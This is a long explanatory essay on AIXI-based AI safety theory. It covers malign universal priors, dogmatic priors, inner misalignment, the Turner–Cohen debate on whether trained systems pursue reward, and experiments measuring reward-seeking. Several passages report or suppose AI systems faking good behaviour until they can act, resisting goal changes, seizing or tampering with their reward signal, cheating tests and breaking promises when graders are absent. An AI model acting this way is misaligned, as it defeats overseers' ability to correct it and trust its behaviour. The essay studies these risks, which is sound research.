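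| Agent | Can represent an agent like itself | Treats its own action as evidence about others |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | No | Yes |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | No |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | No |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Yes | Yes |

Theorists have shown that an AIXI-like agent can include itself in its model of the world and reason consistently about equally powerful agents. However, every agent in the table has unlimited computation.

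### Self-improvement with limited computation

An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from a faster algorithm or a bigger computer, so a model of such an agent can't show when a limited agent would want either. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and it also applies to the other repairs.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify, within its limits on computation time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Self-modification then needs no special treatment, since changing the agent means changing some bits. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It can rank possible agents, but it does not explain how an agent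 should decide whether to rewrite itself.

That decision is hard because the agent has to judge a successor whose choices it can't predict. If a chess program could work out which moves a stronger program would make, it could play those moves itself. The agent has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much earlier upgrades improved its results. It generally can't rely on proof instead because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of logic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that demanded such a proof could not approve a successor whose reasoning was as powerful as its own. It could approve a weaker one, but a chain of successors built this way would lose some reasoning power at every step.

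Wyeth expects fairly small changes to AIXI to overcome most problems of embeddedness. Wyeth would also like to prove that straightforward approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, which nobody has done yet. Another goal is to find out what would enable them to, so that developers could avoid it.

Even such a proof would not rule out improvement by other means. A dualist agent can't represent a change to itself, but it can represent a computer in its environment and predict what a program would do on it. It could therefore write a better AI system as it would build any other tool. Wyeth accepts that increasingly powerful systems might automate the construction of their successors in this way, even if they never understood that they were machines of the same kind.

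## Hostile hypotheses inside the universal prior

AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that describe other worlds, some with intelligent inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants might deliberately mislead anyone who used the universal prior to make important decisions. Theorists call a prior "malign" if it can be influenced in this way. The argument concerns prediction, so it applies to Solomonoff's method as well as to AIXI.

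### Christiano's argument

1. A short program can generate a whole universe. The universal prior ignores running time, so a program doesn't lose weight by taking trillions of years.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings, who come to control much of what happens there.
3. Some of those beings discover that their universe follows simple laws. They infer that it is among the likelier hypotheses of anyone who predicts with the universal prior.
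4. Some of them want influence in other universes. They work out where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision. Then they reproduce the data that this person has seen, in a place where a short program would read them out.
5. A program that generates their universe and reads out these data fits the evidence as well as the truth does. It may also be short enough to have a large share of the probability.
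6. When the decision comes, the beings change the data, and the prediction changes with them.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu estimates program lengths using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for which cell to read would take about 16 bytes (128 bits), with a wider range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. These are guesses because nobody has found such a starting pattern.

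A detour through another universe could make a program shorter. Xu compares it to a version of the programming language Python in which people must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in that version is to type one command that runs ordinary Python, then write the rest in ordinary Python.

### Comparing program lengths

Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the world that predicts Predictoria and the world that interferes Adversaria. The post quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor. Suppose the two worlds have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion replicas of Predictoria, each with hidden machines that can alter important events. In either case, the length of the shortest program is roughly

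$$K(\text{laws})+K(\text{starting conditions}\mid\text{laws})+K(\text{pointer})$$

where the pointer says where in the universe to find the observer's data. Here are some invented lengths in bits.

| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Replica in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 400 | 400 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to the observer | 300 | 290 |
| **Total** | **800** | **790** |

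The replica's program is 10 bits shorter, which gives it $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two hypotheses, the predictor would assign 99.9% probability to being in a replica. That probability would fall to 0.1% if the replica's pointer took 310 bits instead of 290, a difference of less than three characters of ordinary text.

Simulations and hostile intentions arise when the laws in the replica's program run forward from the starting conditions, so the program doesn't need to mention them. This answers the objection that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that only predicts well.

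Wei Dai gives each replica about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion of them would together far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that running a trillion replicas multiplies the weight by a trillion. One reason to agree with Wyeth is that specifying one replica out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by roughly a trillion.

### Objections and replies

Wyeth originally objected that a simulation only adds complexity, because the program has to describe Adversaria and then still find the right observer. The reply is that a program describing the real Predictoria also needs many bits to find the observer. The universal prior allows percepts to come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the program must use bits to specify a sensor attached to a thinking machine. Adversaria replicates only places where somebody makes important decisions,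 so its program needs no extra bits for part of that description. Wyeth now considers it unclear which program is shorter.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) offers a stronger version of the objection. If the beings choose their target from a set of important and exploitable worlds, a program could choose from the same set without containing any beings who might have a motive to turn hostile. This would shorten the program by the same amount. Both programs must specify which world it is and where in that world the data come from. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with beings really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

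The dispute then depends on whether it takes fewer bits to define "an important and exploitable world" or to generate a universe whose inhabitants work out that definition. Xu guesses 128 bits for the universe, plus 10 more if only one civilisation in a thousand tries the scheme. To be shorter, the direct definition would have to fit into about 17 characters, which seems very hard. At the top of Xu's range, it could run to about 1,000 characters, which is much easier. Nobody knows either length, so the objection weakens Christiano's argument without refuting it.

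The argument also requires the beings to predict too much. They live in a computable universe, so they cannot run the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that they could study only a computable substitute. They could influence this substitute only if its hypotheses included their own universe, so simulating someone who uses it would mean simulating themselves at reduced speed. By the time the simulation reached the moment they wanted to influence, that moment would be in their own past.

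One reader replied that the beings could reason about the predictor without simulating it, just as an expert can guess how a government will weigh the advice of ten experts without cloning the government and the other nine. This is a fair reply, but if the beings can only guess ten bits of data that Predictoria's laws determine exactly, their program's weight falls by a factor of 1,024.

Every important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against Adversaria. Suppose the replica hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the real one and predicts an even chance of interference at each important moment. After ten uneventful moments, the two hypotheses are equally likely. Wei Dai answers that Adversaria can stop a replica after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, so some replicas always match Predictoria's record. Wyeth points out that a complete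 hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the threat fades, though it could influence Predictoria for many years first.

The beings might need to succeed only once, for example by persuading the predictor to build a machine that serves them. Solomonoff's guarantee limits the total number of prediction errors but not when they happen. Abram Demski writes in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses them, even when the prior is nearly optimal for prediction.

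Civilisations with opposite aims might cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that the simplest one could dominate, because a civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has 1,024 times the influence.

### Why Wyeth changed position

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the universal prior seemed a sound way of reasoning. If the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation, Wyeth thought, people should too, and there would be no attack. Conversations at a conference changed Wyeth's mind, especially an explanation from the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

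People know that anything that makes predictions about the universe is part of it, so they aren't surprised to find themselves on an inhabited planet. An agent that uses the universal prior doesn't know this, just as AIXI doesn't know that it runs on a chip. For such an agent, it is a remarkable coincidence that its percepts come from a robot's camera and not from a cloud of dust. A universe containing beings who chose that camera would explain this. Wyeth compares this reasoning to that of a dualist who argues that they were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so a thinking being must have created the world.

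Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses the universal prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Predictoria would have to be able to work out what Adversaria wanted.

Real machines cannot run programs that simulate universes. According to a review of Xu's article, however, any powerful agent could reach the same conclusion by reasoning about other universes in general terms, if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and percepts. This version of the problem doesn't need unlimited computation, but it still needs the dualist assumption, because a machine that took for granted that it was one computer among many would not be surprised to find itself in one.

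### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

A prior can mislead AIXI without any simulated beings. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as never leaving the first room of a building. Let $\xi$ be the ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

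$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal.

An agent that has always followed the policy gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, deviating from the policy is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI is 99% sure that leaving the room leads to hell and values leaving at less than 0.01. If it expects a value of 0.02 from staying, it stays, even if the next room would give the maximum reward at every step.

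Experience inside the room cannot correct the belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts there. The agent in Cohen's camera example faced a similar ambiguity, but it had to give up only one step to run its test. Here the agent expects to lose all its future reward if it runs the test.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can hold AIXI to a policy that is right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. AIXI is vulnerable because its long planning horizon lets the threat of later punishment deter it from changing policy. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not be deterred.

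Other bad priors cause different failures. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, an "indifference prior" makes every action look equally good, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from acting.

Leike and Hutter consider the universal machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors unnatural. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose one by accident, since the dogmatic machine has a particular policy built into it. But theorists have no accepted test for whether a machine is natural. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another failed because no stable ranking exists.

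Designers might use a dogmatic prior to hold AIXI to a harmless policy, but the theorem guarantees that AIXI will follow the policy only while it expects more than $\varepsilon$ reward from doing so. If people were about to switch it off permanently, its expected reward could fall below that level, and it would have little to lose by deviating from the policy.

Exploration can correct a dogmatic belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred would come from $\xi$, and the agent might then leave the room. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, which has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

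A teacher could instead force the agent out of the room. A single positive reward afterwards would eliminate $\nu$. This is safer for the agent if the teacher knows that the next room is harmless, but the teacher must first discover the agent's false belief.

### False beliefs about the source of reward

A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objected that AIXI leaves out inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its training rewarded. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so it can't acquire the wrong one. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn how its environment generates reward, and that a hostile hypothesis with too much weight could give it a lasting false belief about that process.

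Suppose engineers reward an agent for cleaning a factory, but its prior makes it almost certain that all reward will end if it ever steps off the blue tiles. It cleans the blue tiles and never leaves them. The agent is maximising expected reward, as AIXI always does, but its false belief about what produces reward makes it seem to an observer to value blue tiles for their own sake.

A false belief could also make an agent seek power. A hostile hypothesis might predict the usual rewards until today, then the maximum reward forever if the agent hands the factory's computers to a certain program. An agent that believes this hypothesis may hand them over. It will discover the mistake when the reward fails to arrive, but by then the program may be in control.

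Wyeth says this may look a lot like goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal matters when people try to correct the agent, because evidence that the other tiles are safe would change AIXI's behaviour but not that of a system that valued blue tiles for their own sake. Until AIXI receives that evidence, the two might act alike, and AIXI's false belief gives it a reason to avoid testing the other tiles. Wyeth also grants that trained systems, unlike AIXI, may not be trying to maximise reward at all.

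Another commenter claimed that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubted that it was likely in highly advanced agents. Christiano's 2016 post does predate an influential 2019 paper on inner misalignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. But Cohen and Hutter trace a related worry to Yudkowsky in 2008. He worried that a system trained to imitate people might need a part that directs its attention, and that this part might seek control of the world to predict better. It is therefore doubtful that the idea began with AIXI, even if inner misalignment does resemble the problem Christiano described.

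Demski's account of inner misalignment describes what the cases have in common. A rich set of hypotheses contains some hostile ones that pursue goals of their own. Some of these will score very well, so a powerful search that keeps only high-scoring hypotheses might select one. The obvious defence is to prefer short programs, but Demski knows of no proof that hostile programs must be longer than harmless ones. Penalising slow programs would disfavour those that simulate universes, but a fast program could still plan, and it could spread a long hostile calculation over many steps.

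AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, so with rewards between 0 and 1, a hostile hypothesis needs a substantial share of the probability to outweigh strong evidence for another plan. Training, by contrast, usually produces a single network, so if that network is hostile, there may be no harmless alternative to outweigh it.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) proposes keeping several plausible models and asking a human for help whenever they disagree. If at least one of the models is accurate and harmless, a hostile model can't change the output alone, but it can still force the system to keep asking for help.

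## Whether trained systems pursue reward as AIXI does

AIXI can hold false beliefs about where reward comes from, but it can't stop pursuing reward, because its equation gives it no other goal. Developers don't write such an equation for a trained system. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually change the weights until the network performs well. The trained network may pursue reward, or it may pursue something else that coincided with reward during training. In the second case, the arguments about AIXI seizing its reward signal don't apply to it. This objection to reasoning from AIXI is as serious as any, and faster computers would not remove it.

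### What reward does to a network

Policy gradient methods are a common way to train a network by reinforcement learning. In their simplest form, each action leads to this change in the weights:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a$ after history $h$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The last term points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward controls how far the weights move in that direction.

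Suppose a network keeps one score for each of two actions and starts by choosing them equally often. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to about 73%, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 50%. The training program uses the reward to update the scores, but the network need not receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it. AIXI, by contrast, receives the reward as part of its percept and chooses actions by predicting future rewards.

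This difference matters most for actions the system has never tried. AIXI can work out that pressing a certain button would bring the maximum reward, and press it at the first opportunity. The formula above strengthens only actions the network has taken and similar ones. A network with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each session has about a 0.1% chance of pressing it at least once in 1,000 sessions.

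### Turner's argument

The best-known statement of the objection is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed the argument in conversations with Quintin Pope. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on reward, will generally not produce agents whose main goal is the reward signal. In his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network by strengthening the computations that led to it.

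For example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the button is pressed, so the training strengthens whatever parts of the network recognise rubbish and move it. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network. On Turner's account, the robot has no reason to seize the button, because nothing in its past training strengthened a desire for button presses, and pressing the button would only make the robot more likely to press it again.

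Turner disputes the common reply that networks must want reward because training selects those that get a lot of it. The counterexample is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, training selects equally for pursuing reward, the goal and red objects.

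An AIXI-like agent would try to find out which of these its reward depends on, as in the box and camera example. Turner's robot has no reason to do so, because it has acquired a habit or a desire rather than a hypothesis about what it is supposed to maximise.

Turner adds that an intelligent agent with some other goal would avoid becoming a reward optimiser. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it can foresee that seizing the button would change its desires and that the rooms would then stay dirty. Omohundro predicted this kind of goal preservation, which works against wireheading. But Pope remarks in a note to the essay that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its goals. So even if Turner is right, people could lose control of the training process. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource-seeking agent, which receives no reward signal, is a better model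 of that danger than AIXI.

### What the objection says about AIXI

Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser and writes that it will always kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward is something like a constant. "Always" is too strong, since AIXI complies when a takeover is too unlikely to succeed. Turner mainly argues that this is irrelevant in practice, because no real system appears to approach AIXI or AIXItl as reinforcement learning makes it more intelligent.

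Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but only under demanding conditions. In value iteration, a program keeps a table of every possible state of the world and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner points out that people don't learn this way. A real agent that had to try every action at least once would soon kill itself, so its designers wouldn't make it explore that way.

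The objection applies to some learning methods more than others. Turner later specified that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's choices directly and don't require it to predict their consequences. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen instead describes a reinforcement learning agent as a program that learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then chooses actions to maximise them. Such an agent pursues reward by definition. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer gwern also considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two sides are therefore partly describing different systems. For present-day AI, the question is whether training by methods like those Turner addresses produces a network that behaves like Cohen's agent.

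Turner and Pope developed shard theory, an account of what such training does produce. It describes learned values as many separate drives, or shards, each active mainly in situations like those that formed it. A person might have one shard that responds to friends and another that responds to food. A system made of shards has no single quantity that it tries to maximise everywhere, so AIXI would be a poor model of it. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth complains that shard theory is much less rigorously defined than AIXI. This is fair, but if trained systems are made of shards, AIXI's rigour would not make it a better model of them.

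Turner has since withdrawn one argument from 2022, that reward-seeking was very unlikely to become a network's main goal because the network would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward, graders and misbehaving AI before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about earning reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

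### Cohen's reply

Cohen replied to Turner and Pope while defending the first of the six assumptions behind the claim that advanced agents would intervene in their reward. Cohen returns to the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, and argues that no agent can do very well at this without deliberately trying to maximise its reward. An agent that learned to do this in games would have reason to try the same strategy elsewhere, and would find that it worked.

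One objector suggested that the agent could start with some idea of what counts as success in a game and adjust it, as people do. Cohen regards this as the same strategy in different words, since the player learns what success is from the score. Another reader said that an agent might chase a high score because it was competitive or enjoyed games, without valuing reward for its own sake. Cohen replied that the deeper motive makes no difference to the argument, just as anyone could predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, without knowing why he wanted to go in.

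The reply holds as long as the agent pursues reward, but the motive matters once the agent can get what it wants some other way. An agent that seeks high scores only to avoid having its goals changed would stop seeking them once nobody could change its goals, whereas an agent that valued reward itself would keep seeking it and would guard its reward signal as AIXI would.

Cohen's argument also uses "reward" in two senses. In the video game, reward is a score that the agent can see and needs to learn from. In the policy gradient formula, it is a number that scales the change in the weights. A network could become excellent at working out what each new game's score depends on without pursuing the number in the training program. The argument shows that a flexible agent must be able to model where a score comes from. Showing that the agent tries to control the number used in training would take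 a further argument about how the network generalises.

### The dispute over human instincts

People are the most familiar learners that don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems, and the two sides disagree about why. Turner holds that people acquire their values largely through reinforcement learning in the brain. Someone who comes to care about dogs, for example, then refuses to become a person who cares only about reward. If that is right, people are evidence that reinforcement learning can produce agents with goals other than reward.

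Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many feel attracted to others before they have had any romantic contact, so past rewards can't have taught them the desire. Cohen suspects that similar instincts make people dislike easy ways of triggering pleasure, such as chewing food and spitting it out when they are already full. If evolution built many goals directly into the brain, then the fact that people don't make reward their overriding goal is weak evidence about how a machine without such instincts would behave.

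A reader objected that this misdescribes shard theory, in which the brain also has a system for learning to predict and reward circuits specified by the genes. These circuits could account for much of what Cohen calls instinct. *Two notions of a goal* likewise holds that people are born aiming for very few particular states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. A list of instincts can't settle the matter for either side, because a reward circuit that responds to faces or snakes could produce much the same behaviour as an inborn goal concerning them.

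Cohen says that people don't chase reward at all costs because some of their goals came from a source other than reward. Even if that is right, it partly supports Turner's conclusion about language models, which learn to imitate vast amounts of human writing before anyone rewards them. The habits and apparent values they pick up from that writing could survive reinforcement learning, as instincts survive a person's upbringing, though this becomes less likely as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training.

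### Wyeth's three ways to stop pursuing reward

Wyeth took up the same question in 2026, in the discussion below *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Today's systems mostly receive no rewards while people use them. Wyeth expects this to change, because companies want systems that work on long tasks and keep learning as they go. Such a system might receive many updates during a single job, and its developers would have good reason to show it its rewards directly. That would look a lot like AIXI's situation. "The question is, will they listen?" Wyeth asks, and lists three ways in which a system on its way to superintelligence might not:

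1. Its situation changes after training. Rewards no longer lead to changes in its weights, so whatever it was pursuing stops making sense, and nobody can say what it does next.
2. It reflects on itself and stops caring about reward. It might realise, for instance, that it is a physical part of the world and that its rewards are just more physics. It then fakes good behaviour until it has a promising chance to act.
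3. It never cared about reward, only about something that usually accompanied it. People see no difference through several releases, until the year changes or somebody gives it a very strange instruction, and the two come apart.

Conversations with Cohen led Wyeth to take the change of heart and the hidden substitute goal less seriously, especially the latter. A competent system will have had an incentive to maximise reward, and almost nothing else, across a huge range of tasks and through several abrupt changes in how its developers train it. Researchers worry about neural networks only because networks generalise well. To the extent that they do, Wyeth argues, they should generalise somewhat as AIXI does. If the start of a new year could disrupt a system's goal, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also disrupt its abilities.

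This argument wrongly assumes that training corrects goals as reliably as abilities. A false belief about how engines work will sooner or later lose the system reward, and training will then correct it, but a wrong goal loses no reward as long as it leads to the right actions. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin still moved through it competently, so a change of circumstances can expose a wrong goal while leaving the abilities intact. Wyeth's answer works better for very varied training, in which the coin would have been somewhere else often enough to correct the mistake. Even then, training corrects only the differences that affect reward in situations the system meets.

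Wyeth gives no similar reason for discounting the change after training. Continual learning would help, since a system that kept receiving rewards would not face that change. Wyeth is still confused about parts of the question and isn't convinced there is a problem, but says developers should not proceed as if there were none.

### The case for resemblance

Trained systems resemble AIXI most clearly in how they learn to predict. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the network predicts the next piece of a text and is penalized more the less probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Genewein and colleagues regard this as a limited form of universal prediction.

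A simple case shows why. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, the probability that it came from the first coin is 90%, so the best prediction for another head is

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$$

A network that minimises its average loss on these sequences will learn to answer 82%, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. If the sequences instead come from every possible program, weighted by length, the network with the lowest possible loss predicts as Solomonoff's method does. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a limited version of this in 2024 by training networks on the output of random programs. Their results suggest that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction. Ordinary language models train on human writing, which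 is not a random sample of programs, so they learn a prior suited to that writing instead.

Being good at prediction does not give a system a goal. Solomonoff's method predicts without pursuing anything, and AIXI pursues reward only because Hutter added rewards and a planner. Wyeth argues that modern AI has counterparts to both parts of AIXI, since pretraining produces a predictive model and later training uses rewards. But Wyeth concedes that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no visible planning step, so the universal-AI picture may make such systems seem more transparent than they are.

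An agent may be able to perform about as well as AIXI without planning as AIXI does. In 2026 Kim and Lee described a universal agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts how much total reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that its behaviour comes close to optimal in the long run, provided that one of its hypotheses is accurate. So a system without an explicit world model may still pursue what AIXI pursues. The result does not refute Turner's objection, because Kim and Lee's agent, like AIXI, compares predicted rewards by definition, whereas a policy network need not compare them.

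### What an experiment would have to distinguish

One reader of Wyeth's post suggested using AIXI as a baseline to study when trained agents do and don't resemble it. Counting exploits is not enough to tell whether a system pursues reward as AIXI does, because systems with different motives can all exploit a flaw in a test. But those systems should respond differently when their beliefs or opportunities change.

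| What drives the system | It learns that the grader rewards something new | It could set its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that earned reward in training | Carries on as before | Has no particular interest |
| The task itself | Still does the task | Declines, or guards the signal to protect its goal |
| The grader's approval | Follows the grader | Depends on whether a faked score counts as approval |
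| The reward it receives, as with AIXI | Follows the grader while that pays best | Sets it to the maximum if the gain exceeds the risk |

A trained system might do its task out of habit, out of devotion to the task, because it wants approval from its grader (whatever scores its work, usually another program), or because it wants reward as AIXI does. Experiments on the system's beliefs can distinguish the first two explanations from the last two, but only an opportunity to tamper with the grading can show whether the system wants approval or reward.

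### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards cause its behaviour. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

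Telling a model in its instructions what a grader rewards is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model recognised a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training on invented articles and textbooks:

1. One copy of a model learns from documents in which graders reward one style of computer code and another authority prefers the opposite style. The authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation.
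2. A second copy learns from documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the first style.

If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $\neg f$ is the opposite style. A system that always followed the grader would score 100 points, and a system with a fixed habit would score 0. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why both copies are necessary. If a single copy started writing in the style that the grader rewards, it might simply have read a lot about that style, or have concluded that users like it too.

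During reinforcement learning, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

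Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per case.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
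| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Their main effect was to make it keep its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If its good behaviour depends on that belief, people can't count on that behaviour where no grader is present.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used models for which they had some independent evidence of motives. They trained one model to favour the user, one to favour the grader and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to favour. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was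 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

The results are hard to explain by habit alone. A model that marks difficult tests as "skip" out of habit need not represent a grader, and new beliefs about graders would not change what it does. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended on such beliefs, so the rubbish-collecting robot is not a good model of it, at least in these tasks.

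But the experiment doesn't show that the model pursues reward as AIXI does. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also allow for a model that seeks reward in one setting and not another, which fits shard theory better than AIXI. And the model could only choose which preference to satisfy, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would take over the grader.

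Not every model shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but did not find it. Olmo 3 differs from the model tested originally in too many ways to identify why the results differ, but the result counts against the idea that all reinforcement learning makes a model pursue its grader's approval.

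So far, the evidence about reward tampering is more favourable to Turner. In an experiment he cites, Anthropic gradually nudged versions of Claude towards changing their own reward function, but the models did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. An AIXI-like agent that understood the opportunity would have taken it whenever the expected gain exceeded the risk. The low rate could also mean that the models seldom noticed the opportunity or expected no benefit from it, and more capable models might behave differently.

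### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A network has to learn a separate habit for each kind of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards and doing that can help with all of them. Turner observed in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task while strengthening each particular skill in only a few. *Physics of RL* explores the idea in a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant by the end, however unlikely they are at the start.

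As a much cruder illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the habit suited to each task starts out a million times as strong as reward-seeking. Training lasts 40 rounds, each spent on one task. Every round doubles the strength of reward-seeking, but a habit doubles only in the rounds spent on its own task.

| Number of tasks | Rounds per task | Reward-seeking compared with the habit at the end |
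|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | One-millionth as strong |
| 2 | 20 | About equally strong |
| 4 | 10 | About 1,000 times as strong |

Each row has the same total amount of training. The example favors reward-seeking because it assumes that even a very rare line of thought gets its full share of every update. In a real network, training can strengthen a line of thought only when it contributes to an action.

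Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for describing, in measurable terms, which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

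Skills and strategies other than reward-seeking can also be useful across many tasks. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants and doing it is also a general strategy, and training on varied tasks puts it at a disadvantage only if graders and users disagree. If a flawed grader rewards work that the user would reject, training favours the model that follows the grader. The quality of the graders may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

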